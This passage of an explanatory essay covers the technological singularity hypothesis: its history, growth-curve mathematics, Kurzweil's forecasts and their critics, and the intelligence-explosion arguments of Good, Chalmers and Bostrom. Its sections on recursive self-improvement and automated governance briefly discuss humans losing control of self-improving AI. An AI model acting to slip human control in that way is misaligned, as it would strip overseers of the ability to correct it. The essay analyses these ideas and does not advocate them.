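# The technological singularity: the hypothesis, its critics and its use in debates about automated governance

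## What the singularity hypothesis says, and the ideas needed to follow it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that human life changes radically. Most versions centre on artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at research and engineering, including the engineering of further AI. Writers disagree about whether the defining feature is the speed of change, machines that design better machines, or people's inability to foresee what happens. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of advanced AI, people have used the term inconsistently, and researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) no longer use it much. The term still appears in public debate, including debate about governments and companies that leave decisions to software.

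### The word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. The function 1/x is a simple example. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has a value everywhere except at x = 0.

The word "singularity" entered discussions of human history through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who founded game theory and worked on early computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He wrote that this acceleration made humanity appear to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life as we know it could not continue.

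Later authors have relied on that one sentence more than it warrants. It is Ulam's undated paraphrase, and it directly follows a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day lose interest in science. It does not mention intelligent machines. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his draft of the memoir as "written in haste" to meet a deadline. The passage is good evidence that the word was circulating among mathematicians in the 1950s, but not that von Neumann had a worked-out theory.

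Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its modern sense. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, where he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. The word had two meanings almost from the start. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) concluded from Ulam's sentence that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds essential. Without it, he thought, people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb.

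### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, tried to sort out the confusion in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He identified three schools of thought and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

Accelerating change is the claim that technical progress feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can use them to predict when a given technology will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts the singularity will occur in 2045.

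In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated gains in intelligence, an idea known as the intelligence explosion. In its strong form, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a threshold Yudkowsky borrows from nuclear physics. If ten improvements lead to nine more, and those nine to about eight, the process dies out after roughly a hundred improvements in total, but if ten lead to eleven, each round is larger than the last until something outside the process stops it.

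Vinge claims that there is a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon". In the core version of the claim, a world containing minds smarter than ours would differ from the present in kind, not just in having new gadgets. In the strong version, nobody can predict such a world at all, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, arguing that anyone who could predict its next move could play chess at its level.

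The three core claims support each other, since machines that improve machines would speed up technology and make the resulting world hard to foresee. But Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. If the strong prediction horizon is true, the forecast is worthless, because it depends on the choices of minds that nobody can predict. The forecast is too low if the strong intelligence explosion is true, because research would then run at the speed of chips instead of neurons. The smooth curve can continue to 2099 only if both of these strong claims are false.

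That much of the argument looks right, but it is less clear that the intelligence explosion conflicts with the prediction horizon, and the essay gives no example of such a conflict. The chess case suggests how both could be true. A weak player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict, with great confidence, that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, someone could expect a rapid climb to superhuman intelligence while having no idea what the resulting system would do. The two claims conflict only if "unpredictable" means unpredictable in every respect, which is a very strong reading of the word.

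Kurzweil's date, Good's mechanism of machines redesigning themselves and Vinge's claim that we cannot predict what follows do not fit together as a single position. Evidence for one of these claims also does not automatically support the others. Falling computer prices, for example, are relevant to whether change is accelerating, but they give no reason to think that a machine could redesign itself or that lawmakers cannot plan for the 2040s.

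Other writers classify the meanings differently. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine, though he thought that most of the literature gathers around the same three. One of the nine, almost the reverse of the popular idea, is the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treated the intelligence explosion as the core sense, between a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Yudkowsky, by contrast, held that Vinge's meaning was the original one.

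### Growth curves

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a growth curve. Exponential growth, a term people use loosely for almost any fast growth, is growth at a constant percentage rate, like money at fixed compound interest. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity's size, steeply enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

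One equation covers both:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the level of whatever is growing, such as technology or the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. The constant k sets the pace of growth, and the exponent p determines how strongly the present level of A feeds back into further growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build better AI, starts from the same equation, which economists had long used to model the growth of knowledge.

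If p is below 1, A may keep rising, but its percentage growth rate falls as it does, so growth is slower than exponential. If p equals 1, the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A, and A grows without limit as it approaches a finite time.

To find the date of the wall, ask how long each small step takes. Raising A by a small amount dA takes dA/(k·A^p) years. Adding up the times of all the steps, from the starting level A0 to infinity, gives the total. When p is 1 or less, that sum has no limit and A never gets there. When p is above 1, the later steps take so little time that even infinitely many of them fit into a finite period:

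t* = 1/(k(p−1)A0^(p−1))

With a starting level of 1, a k of 0.1 a year and a p of 1.5, t* = 1/(0.1 × 0.5 × 1), which is 20 years. The table compares this curve with two others that have the same starting level and the same initial growth rate of 10% a year.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
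| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | no finite value |

On the exponential curve, A doubles every 6.9 years indefinitely. On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 20 years.

The date at which the curve becomes infinite is very sensitive to p. Lowering p from 1.5 to 1.1 moves it from year 20 to year 100. After ten years, the curve with p at 1.1 has reached 2.87, against 2.72 for the plain exponential. Ordinary measurement errors could easily hide this gap of about 5%, even though only the first curve reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the same warning about AI, where the available measures of capability are rough and noisy.

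A rising growth rate is not enough to show that a curve is hyperbolic, although people often infer this. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. For example, if dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, the percentage growth rate rises without end, but A is finite at every date.

Hardly anyone reads the infinity as a physical forecast. Sandberg compares it to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where those theories stop applying. World population offers a real example. It fitted a hyperbola quite well for most of recorded history, and in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the curve would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Actual population began to leave the curve around 1970, and on the predicted date it was a little over eight billion. The blog post *singularity as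 phase transition* (2011), which discusses such models, attributes the departure mostly to falling fertility.

An infinity in a growth formula thus means that something missing from the equation, such as a shortage, a physical limit or a change in how people behave, will take over before t*. The formula does not identify the missing factor or the level that A will have reached by then. It therefore does not support believers who treat t* as a fixed date for the singularity. None of the three claims needs infinity, and a hyperbola that fits for only a few years could still describe an enormous rise. Sandberg complains that some critics overlook this and reject the whole subject because nothing real can be infinite.

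### Superintelligence, self-improvement and automated governance

A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers suggests that it would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. This definition depends on intelligence being comparable across such different creatures, and Chalmers admits that one might question this.

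The US government has recently begun using "superintelligence" more broadly. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order tells departments to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead, though AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A federal office may now apply the term to a system that only sorts forms.

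Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to cases in which people still do almost all the work as well as to full automation, and to loops whose gains soon fizzle out, so the term does not imply an explosion. By that standard, recursive self-improvement has begun, since AI already helps to write the code for new AI systems. Whether the loop would run away depends on whether p in the equation above is greater than 1, and for how long.

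Automated governance is the use of algorithms, by a state or a company, to make, apply or enforce decisions that bind people. Examples include a program that decides whether a claimant receives a housing benefit and a camera network that reads number plates and sends out fines.

Neither example needs a superintelligence, or even a very clever program. Automated governance is related to the singularity hypothesis because both concern decisions that pass from people to machines. Recursive self-improvement involves decisions about what to research and how to build the next system, while automated governance involves decisions about who gets paid and who gets fined. Warnings about the future often treat the two as one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and, as Giella reports,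 he urged leaders not to permit a "handover" of society to AI. The loss of control in his first statement comes from the speed of machine research. A handover could also happen slowly, one office at a time, with software that never improves itself. Some political theorists call the result algocracy, rule in which algorithms structure decisions and limit human participation in them.

Vinge touched on the slower kind in an aside in 1993. One project he recommended was software to help small teams think together, but he added in brackets that he did not mean it for political meetings, where such automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

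## Kurzweil's version: a singularity extrapolated from exponential trends

Kurzweil derives his singularity from a general claim about history, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes biological evolution and technology as one continuous process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. DNA allowed faster experiments than the first cells could manage, some of those experiments led to brains, and creatures with brains and thumbs used each generation of tools to make a better one. Because the tools improve, the stages get shorter. Kurzweil adds a second feedback, in which people spend more on improving a technology once it becomes cheap and useful, so its growth rate also rises.

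He applies the law to two quantities. One is the rate of "paradigm shifts", his term for fundamental changes of technical approach, which he estimates doubles about every ten years. The other is the power of information technology, such as the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, which he thought was doubling about every year. Only the computing figure can be measured directly.

Kurzweil nevertheless bases his most quoted number on the paradigm-shift rate. He forecasts that the 21st century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at its final rate gives his figure (20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the next, and so on). The lack of a unit for progress matters much more than this discrepancy. Nobody can say whether the years from 2000 to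 2010 contained ten years of progress or twenty, so nobody can check the forecast.

### Why a stalled technology is not supposed to stop the trend

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for long. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off as the method runs out of potential. He claims that a new method then takes over, and that the chain of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth.

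Kurzweil's main example is computing. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, so it cannot apply to machines without chips. Kurzweil instead plotted calculations per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from the whole 20th century. They run from the electromechanical devices of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, which makes Moore's law the fifth paradigm. By his account, growth also accelerated, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to succeed it.

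Critics usually reply that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil discusses the same example, but argues that an evolutionary process draws on resources that do not run out in the same way, namely its own growing stock of tools and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets provide. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but places that limit a couple of centuries away.

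That answer explains why a successor might appear, but not why it should appear soon enough to keep the trend going. The evidence for that timing is four handovers in one industry, which was chosen after the fact because it kept growing. In 1969, someone who extended the trend in how far people had travelled from Earth would have predicted large lunar bases and crews on their way to other planets, but no new paradigm arrived to continue that trend. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected in 2006 that an exponential tendency in technology is not a law like the laws of physics. He seems right, since the handovers are a regularity observed in one field and provide little evidence about the next handover.

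The record since 2001 is mixed on this point. Computing power per dollar has kept rising past the date Kurzweil set for the end of Moore's law, but without the new paradigm he thought this would require. The most recent machines on an updated version of his chart are graphics processors, which are silicon integrated circuits that run many calculations in parallel.

### The model behind the curve

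The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the power of computers per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. This is the growth equation from the previous section with p = 1, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

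His data showed a rising growth rate, which a plain exponential cannot have. He therefore added N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people buy:

dW/dt = C2·N·V

If r is the initial growth rate of knowledge and g the growth rate of spending, the solution is

W = W0·exp[(r/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

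This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. If r is 10% a year and g is 5%, knowledge grows 31-fold in 20 years, against 7.4-fold without the extra spending, and about five billion-fold in 50 years, against 148-fold. The essay's printed solution mistakenly raises an exponential to a power proportional to time, which simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The mistake is harmless because the equations do lead to the double exponential Kurzweil wanted.

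Both curves have a finite value at every date. Kurzweil says that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so fast that it would look like a rupture to people today. He also gives a formula fitted to the 20th-century machines. The doubling times below follow from that formula and show how the curve behaves around the supposed singularity.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
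|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24 | 8.3 months |
| 2059 | 10^31 | 7.0 months |

The doubling time is 8.4 months in 2044, 8.3 in 2045 and 8.2 in 2046. Nothing happens to the curve in 2045.

Kurzweil's model stays finite partly because its equations leave out a feedback he describes in words, in which better computers attract more spending. In the equations, spending depends only on time and would grow at the same rate even if computers stopped improving. If spending instead rose with the square root of knowledge, dW/dt would be proportional to W^1.5, which is the hyperbolic case, and the formula would reach infinity at a finite date. A stronger link between knowledge and computing power would have the same result. Kurzweil makes the two proportional, but calls this "conservative"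 because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. His own text therefore supports either of these small changes. The model also assumes that a given amount of computation always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people have already discovered. Economists who study research productivity dispute this.

Kurzweil's essay predicted that $1,000 would buy the processing capacity of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 6.6 × 10^14 operations per second at the low precision that neural networks tolerate. That is roughly a thirtieth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. His formula gives about that level of performance for 2019, so the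 hardware was three or four years behind the forecast. That is a respectable result for a hardware forecast spanning two decades, but the trend is less regular than the word "law" suggests.

### Where 2045 comes from

Because an exponential curve has no break to mark the singularity, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, sets the date by comparing machine computation with human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation, which starts from the estimates that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and that the world already spends more than $10^11 a year on computation.

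If the world spends $10^12 a year on computing, one year's purchases in the early 2030s would provide 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16, so this would equal ten billion brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's purchases would then have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he chose that as the point of "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

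The date depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold. The same figures would put the singularity in the early 2030s if the threshold were parity with humanity, and after 2045 if it were a trillion. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil says that hardware capacity is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, but he has no comparable curve for software. A legislature that took 2045 as a deadline would be planning around a forecast of how much computation the world will buy that year.

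The book makes the date seem less arbitrary with the phrase "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive. An exponential has no such point, as Hofstadter also noted, because where the curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. The vertical axis in the book's illustration stops at 160. If it went up to a million, the same curve would stay near the bottom for much longer and appear to turn upwards later.

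Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, goes further and argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, so a knee can lie at most about 13% of the way to the ceiling. At that point the exponential is already visibly higher than the S-curve, by about 15%, and the S-curve can still grow by a factor of about eight. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis puts the remaining potential at one order of magnitude, far too little for a billion-fold increase.

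This counts against the view that the knee is real and that we have reached it, but it does not show that computing is near a ceiling. At 1% of the way to its ceiling, an S-curve differs from an exponential by only 1%, so early data cannot locate the ceiling. Data from before the bend also cannot settle whether the chain of S-curves will continue, as Kurzweil believes, or whether a single large S-curve encloses the whole chain, as Modis believes.

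### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

The forecast for human-level AI is easier to test, though Kurzweil has stated it in more than one way. In the 2005 book, he expected computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". In this test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, and Kurzweil took a pass to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of his ideas, quotes a more demanding version, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Kurzweil reaffirmed both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

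With three years to go, the forecast looks much better than it did in 2001. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that very few people could match. By November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was doing most or all of the work in over a quarter of the steps needed to develop its next version, though people still did much of the work in many of the others.

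These uneven results fit the Turing-test version of the forecast better than the version that covers "everything that any human being can do". That phrase includes the best researcher's judgement about which experiment to run and, on a literal reading, plumbing and surgery. AI systems could plausibly meet the conversational standard by 2029 without meeting the literal one.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". It discusses his forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. The forecast was wrong if taken literally, but taken loosely it meant only that digital devices would become smaller and more popular. The 2029 forecast could be reinterpreted in the same way unless its supporters settle on one version before then.

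Success in 2029 would not confirm the whole theory, either. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called reverse engineering of the brain "the most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software of intelligence, and he expected blood-cell-sized robots to scan the brain from inside by 2030. Today's leading systems came from training large neural networks on text and other data. Kurzweil mentioned this route and predicted that machines would read the world's literature on their own, but he considered reverse engineering the brain more promising. He may prove right about the date because he predicted the hardware correctly and other people used it for a method he had ranked lower.

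### The chart of milestones

The law of accelerating returns covers far more than computers, and its broadest evidence is the chart "Countdown to Singularity" in the 2005 book. Each point is a major event in the history of life or technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. Near one end, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and near the other, 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

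The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events. Many of the older ones are stages in human ancestry: mammals, primates, the superfamily of apes, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and finally *Homo sapiens sapiens*. These are nested groups, each younger than the one that contains it, and biologists have divided our own branch very finely. Myers remarked that a chart could track the ancestry of cows in the same way, which would make evolution appear to accelerate towards cows.

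Kurzweil had already addressed this kind of objection in the book by plotting fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The same trend appeared, with more scatter. This rules out the suspicion that he picked the events to make a line, but it does not answer Myers's point. The compilers were all humans describing the history that led to humans, so a museum had as much reason as Kurzweil to include the first primates.

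The lists may also share a bias towards recent events, about which people know more. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that differences in how people remember the recent and the distant past could create an illusion of acceleration. Adding more lists cannot remove an error they all share. Even by authorship, the lists are not fully independent, since Modis wrote two of the fifteen.

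The axes cause a separate problem. An event and its successor must both lie in the past, so the gap between them cannot be longer than the time since the earlier event. This leaves half of the chart empty whatever the history. Evenly spaced events would still give a flat line, but any list that thins out steadily as it goes back will give something close to a straight upward slope. Logarithmic scales also make the scatter look smaller. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, an error by a factor of two moves a point by only 3% of the axis.

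A more serious problem for Kurzweil is that the line does not show exponential growth. Exponential growth gives a straight line when only one axis is logarithmic. Both axes of his chart are logarithmic, so a straight line with this slope means that the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the time from that event to the present. The fraction is about half at both ends of the chart. Life is around four billion years old, and the next event came two billion years after it began. The personal computer was some 29 years old in 2005, and the next event came 14 years after it. If each gap is half of the remaining time, infinitely many events fit in before the date the chart is drawn, just as infinitely many doublings fitted into 20 years in the hyperbolic example.

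Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, part of his online book in progress, *The Technium*. He wrote that on any such graph the singularity will appear to be "just about now". His wording doesn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of logarithmic plot, but his conclusion about the chart is correct. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed the same problem in *The Singularity* (2005). He saw that Kurzweil's points stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. When he extended the line to the previous month, he found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

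Using fifteen lists does not help, because plotting them against "time before present" makes the present the end point. Measuring from 2045 instead of 2005 adds 40 years to the age of every event. This makes no visible difference to the Cambrian explosion but changes the fraction for the personal computer from about a half to a fifth. Only the last few points therefore provide any information about when the curve might end.

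Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, told Kelly that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not to a point of infinity. He wrote that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible. This is consistent with his finite growth curves, but it does not answer Kelly's question of how a trend line could point to a particular date. It is instead a claim about how far ahead people can see, which is Vinge's claim about prediction.

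### The same milestones on an S-curve

Modis compiled much of the data in this dispute but drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined twelve sources with a list of his own to obtain 28 "canonical milestones". Modis explains that their dates generally represent averages of clustered events. Kurzweil reprinted the milestones in his 2005 book as further evidence of smooth acceleration. Modis fitted an S-curve to them and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990.

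The two readings led to different predictions. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis returned to the data about twenty years after his original forecasts. An exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

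This is a better test than any argument about axes, because the forecasts came before the events. Its weakness is that Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and people often recognise one only later. A historian writing in 2050 may well date a milestone to the neural networks of the 2010s or the chatbots of the early 2020s. That would fill one of the gaps in the exponential forecast, but filling the rest would take two more events on the scale of the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure. Kurzweil's lists can't account for the missing milestones, because they end before the period in question.

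Modis, in *The Singularity Myth*, also accuses Kurzweil of failing to define terms precisely, check data carefully and estimate uncertainty. The criticism is fair, but part of it also applies to Modis's own position. The claim that change peaked around 1990 relies on 28 averaged dates, with no agreed definition of a milestone, so it cannot be much more secure than the claim that change will explode in 2045.

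In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner used counts of US patents and of events in the history of science and technology to argue that innovation, relative to the number of people who could produce it, peaked more than a century ago and has declined since. Kurzweil's fifteen lists do not address this argument, because they contain only the most famous events and do not adjust for how many people were working at the time. Huebner's result does not refute the law of accelerating returns, since total output can rise while output per person falls if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Patents are also a poor measure of progress, because patent law changes and a patent for the transistor counts the same as one for a minor improvement to a hinge.

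Huebner's figures do raise a difficulty for any trend that depends on adding people, because the supply of people and the speed at which they think are both limited. Kurzweil recognises that unaided humans could not keep up with the pace he forecasts. He expects machines to take over the work and improve their own designs in an ever faster cycle, which would let the trend continue. His charts contain no evidence about such a cycle, because no machine redesigned itself during the period they cover. The prediction of such a cycle therefore needs a separate argument, which I. J. Good had supplied in 1965.

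## The intelligence explosion: the argument premise by premise

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, needed only a few sentences to make his argument. They come from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that is otherwise mostly about how brains might work. Set out as steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
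2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would therefore need to invent nothing after the first such machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

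Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage with the condition in step 5, but many writers leave it out. Chalmers ends the quotation just before it, with a full stop where Good had a comma, and so does Yudkowsky in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Only the promise that people can stop inventing depends on the condition. The explosion does not, since steps 1 to 4 work equally well for a hostile machine. The condition is also odd, because people would have to trust the machine's instructions for controlling it before they had it under control.

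Good was nonetheless hopeful. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control.

Steps 1 and 2 do not give step 3 enough support, and Chalmers supplies some of what is missing. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, its design is the best they could manage, and a better designer should be able to improve on it. But this reasoning covers only one round of improvement. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by comparison with people, so his definition does not guarantee that the second machine could design a better third one, or that any of the improvements would be large.

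### Chalmers's three premises

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far above human level. Chalmers starts lower. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
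3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if getting from human-level AI to superintelligence took most of a lifetime.

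Chalmers offers two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers replies that his argument depends only on behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

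Predictions of when such AI would arrive have a poor record. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay and later expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers was more cautious, and wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Given AI's recent performance in mathematics and in AI development itself, that now looks too cautious, and the first premise has become the easiest of the three to accept.

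The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, since getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems came from machine learning, so developments since 2010 support the second premise too. A critic could still argue that human intelligence is at or near a maximum. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit, and he seems right, given how many other constraints shaped the brain. Good mentioned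 some of these constraints in 1962, including that a person with too large a head would be top-heavy.

The explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that system can build one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the chain reaches it in 49 generations. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the chain never gets more than about 21% above the human level.

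The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only across those 49 generations. Chalmers identified the thesis as the most promising target for critics. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none had concentrated on it.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same issue into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

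rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If a project applies 10 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 100 units, the system gains a tenth of a point a year.

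The formula is true by definition, just as distance divided by speed gives the time a journey takes, so it provides no evidence for an explosion. It does separate two things that people often treat as one: who is doing the work and how hard the work is becoming. The table varies both, starting with a system at 1 point and the numbers just given.

| Who does the work, and how recalcitrance changes | Start | 5 years | 9 years | 10 years |
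|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only; constant | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| The system, in proportion to its intelligence; constant | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| The system; rises in proportion to its intelligence | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| The system; falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | no finite value |

The second row shows exponential growth and the fourth shows hyperbolic growth. In the third row, the system does all the work and gets better at it every year, yet it progresses no faster than if people had worked at a steady rate. Benthall used this case in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) to show that a self-improving system need not produce an intelligence explosion. He also pointed out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities.

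Bostrom's most dramatic model assumes falling recalcitrance, as in the fourth row. He bases it on the history of computer hardware, but Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that he misreads that history. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be "fast" or "moderate". *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives these as minutes to days and months to years, respectively. Chalmers's timescale of decades would count as a slow takeoff on this scale. Evidence that is enough to support Chalmers's claim may therefore fall far short of supporting Bostrom's.

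### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All of these calculations assume a scale on which intelligence can rise by 10% or a hundredfold. IQ is not such a scale, because a score only shows where a person ranks among other people. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, and a ranking of people cannot measure a machine that outranks them all.

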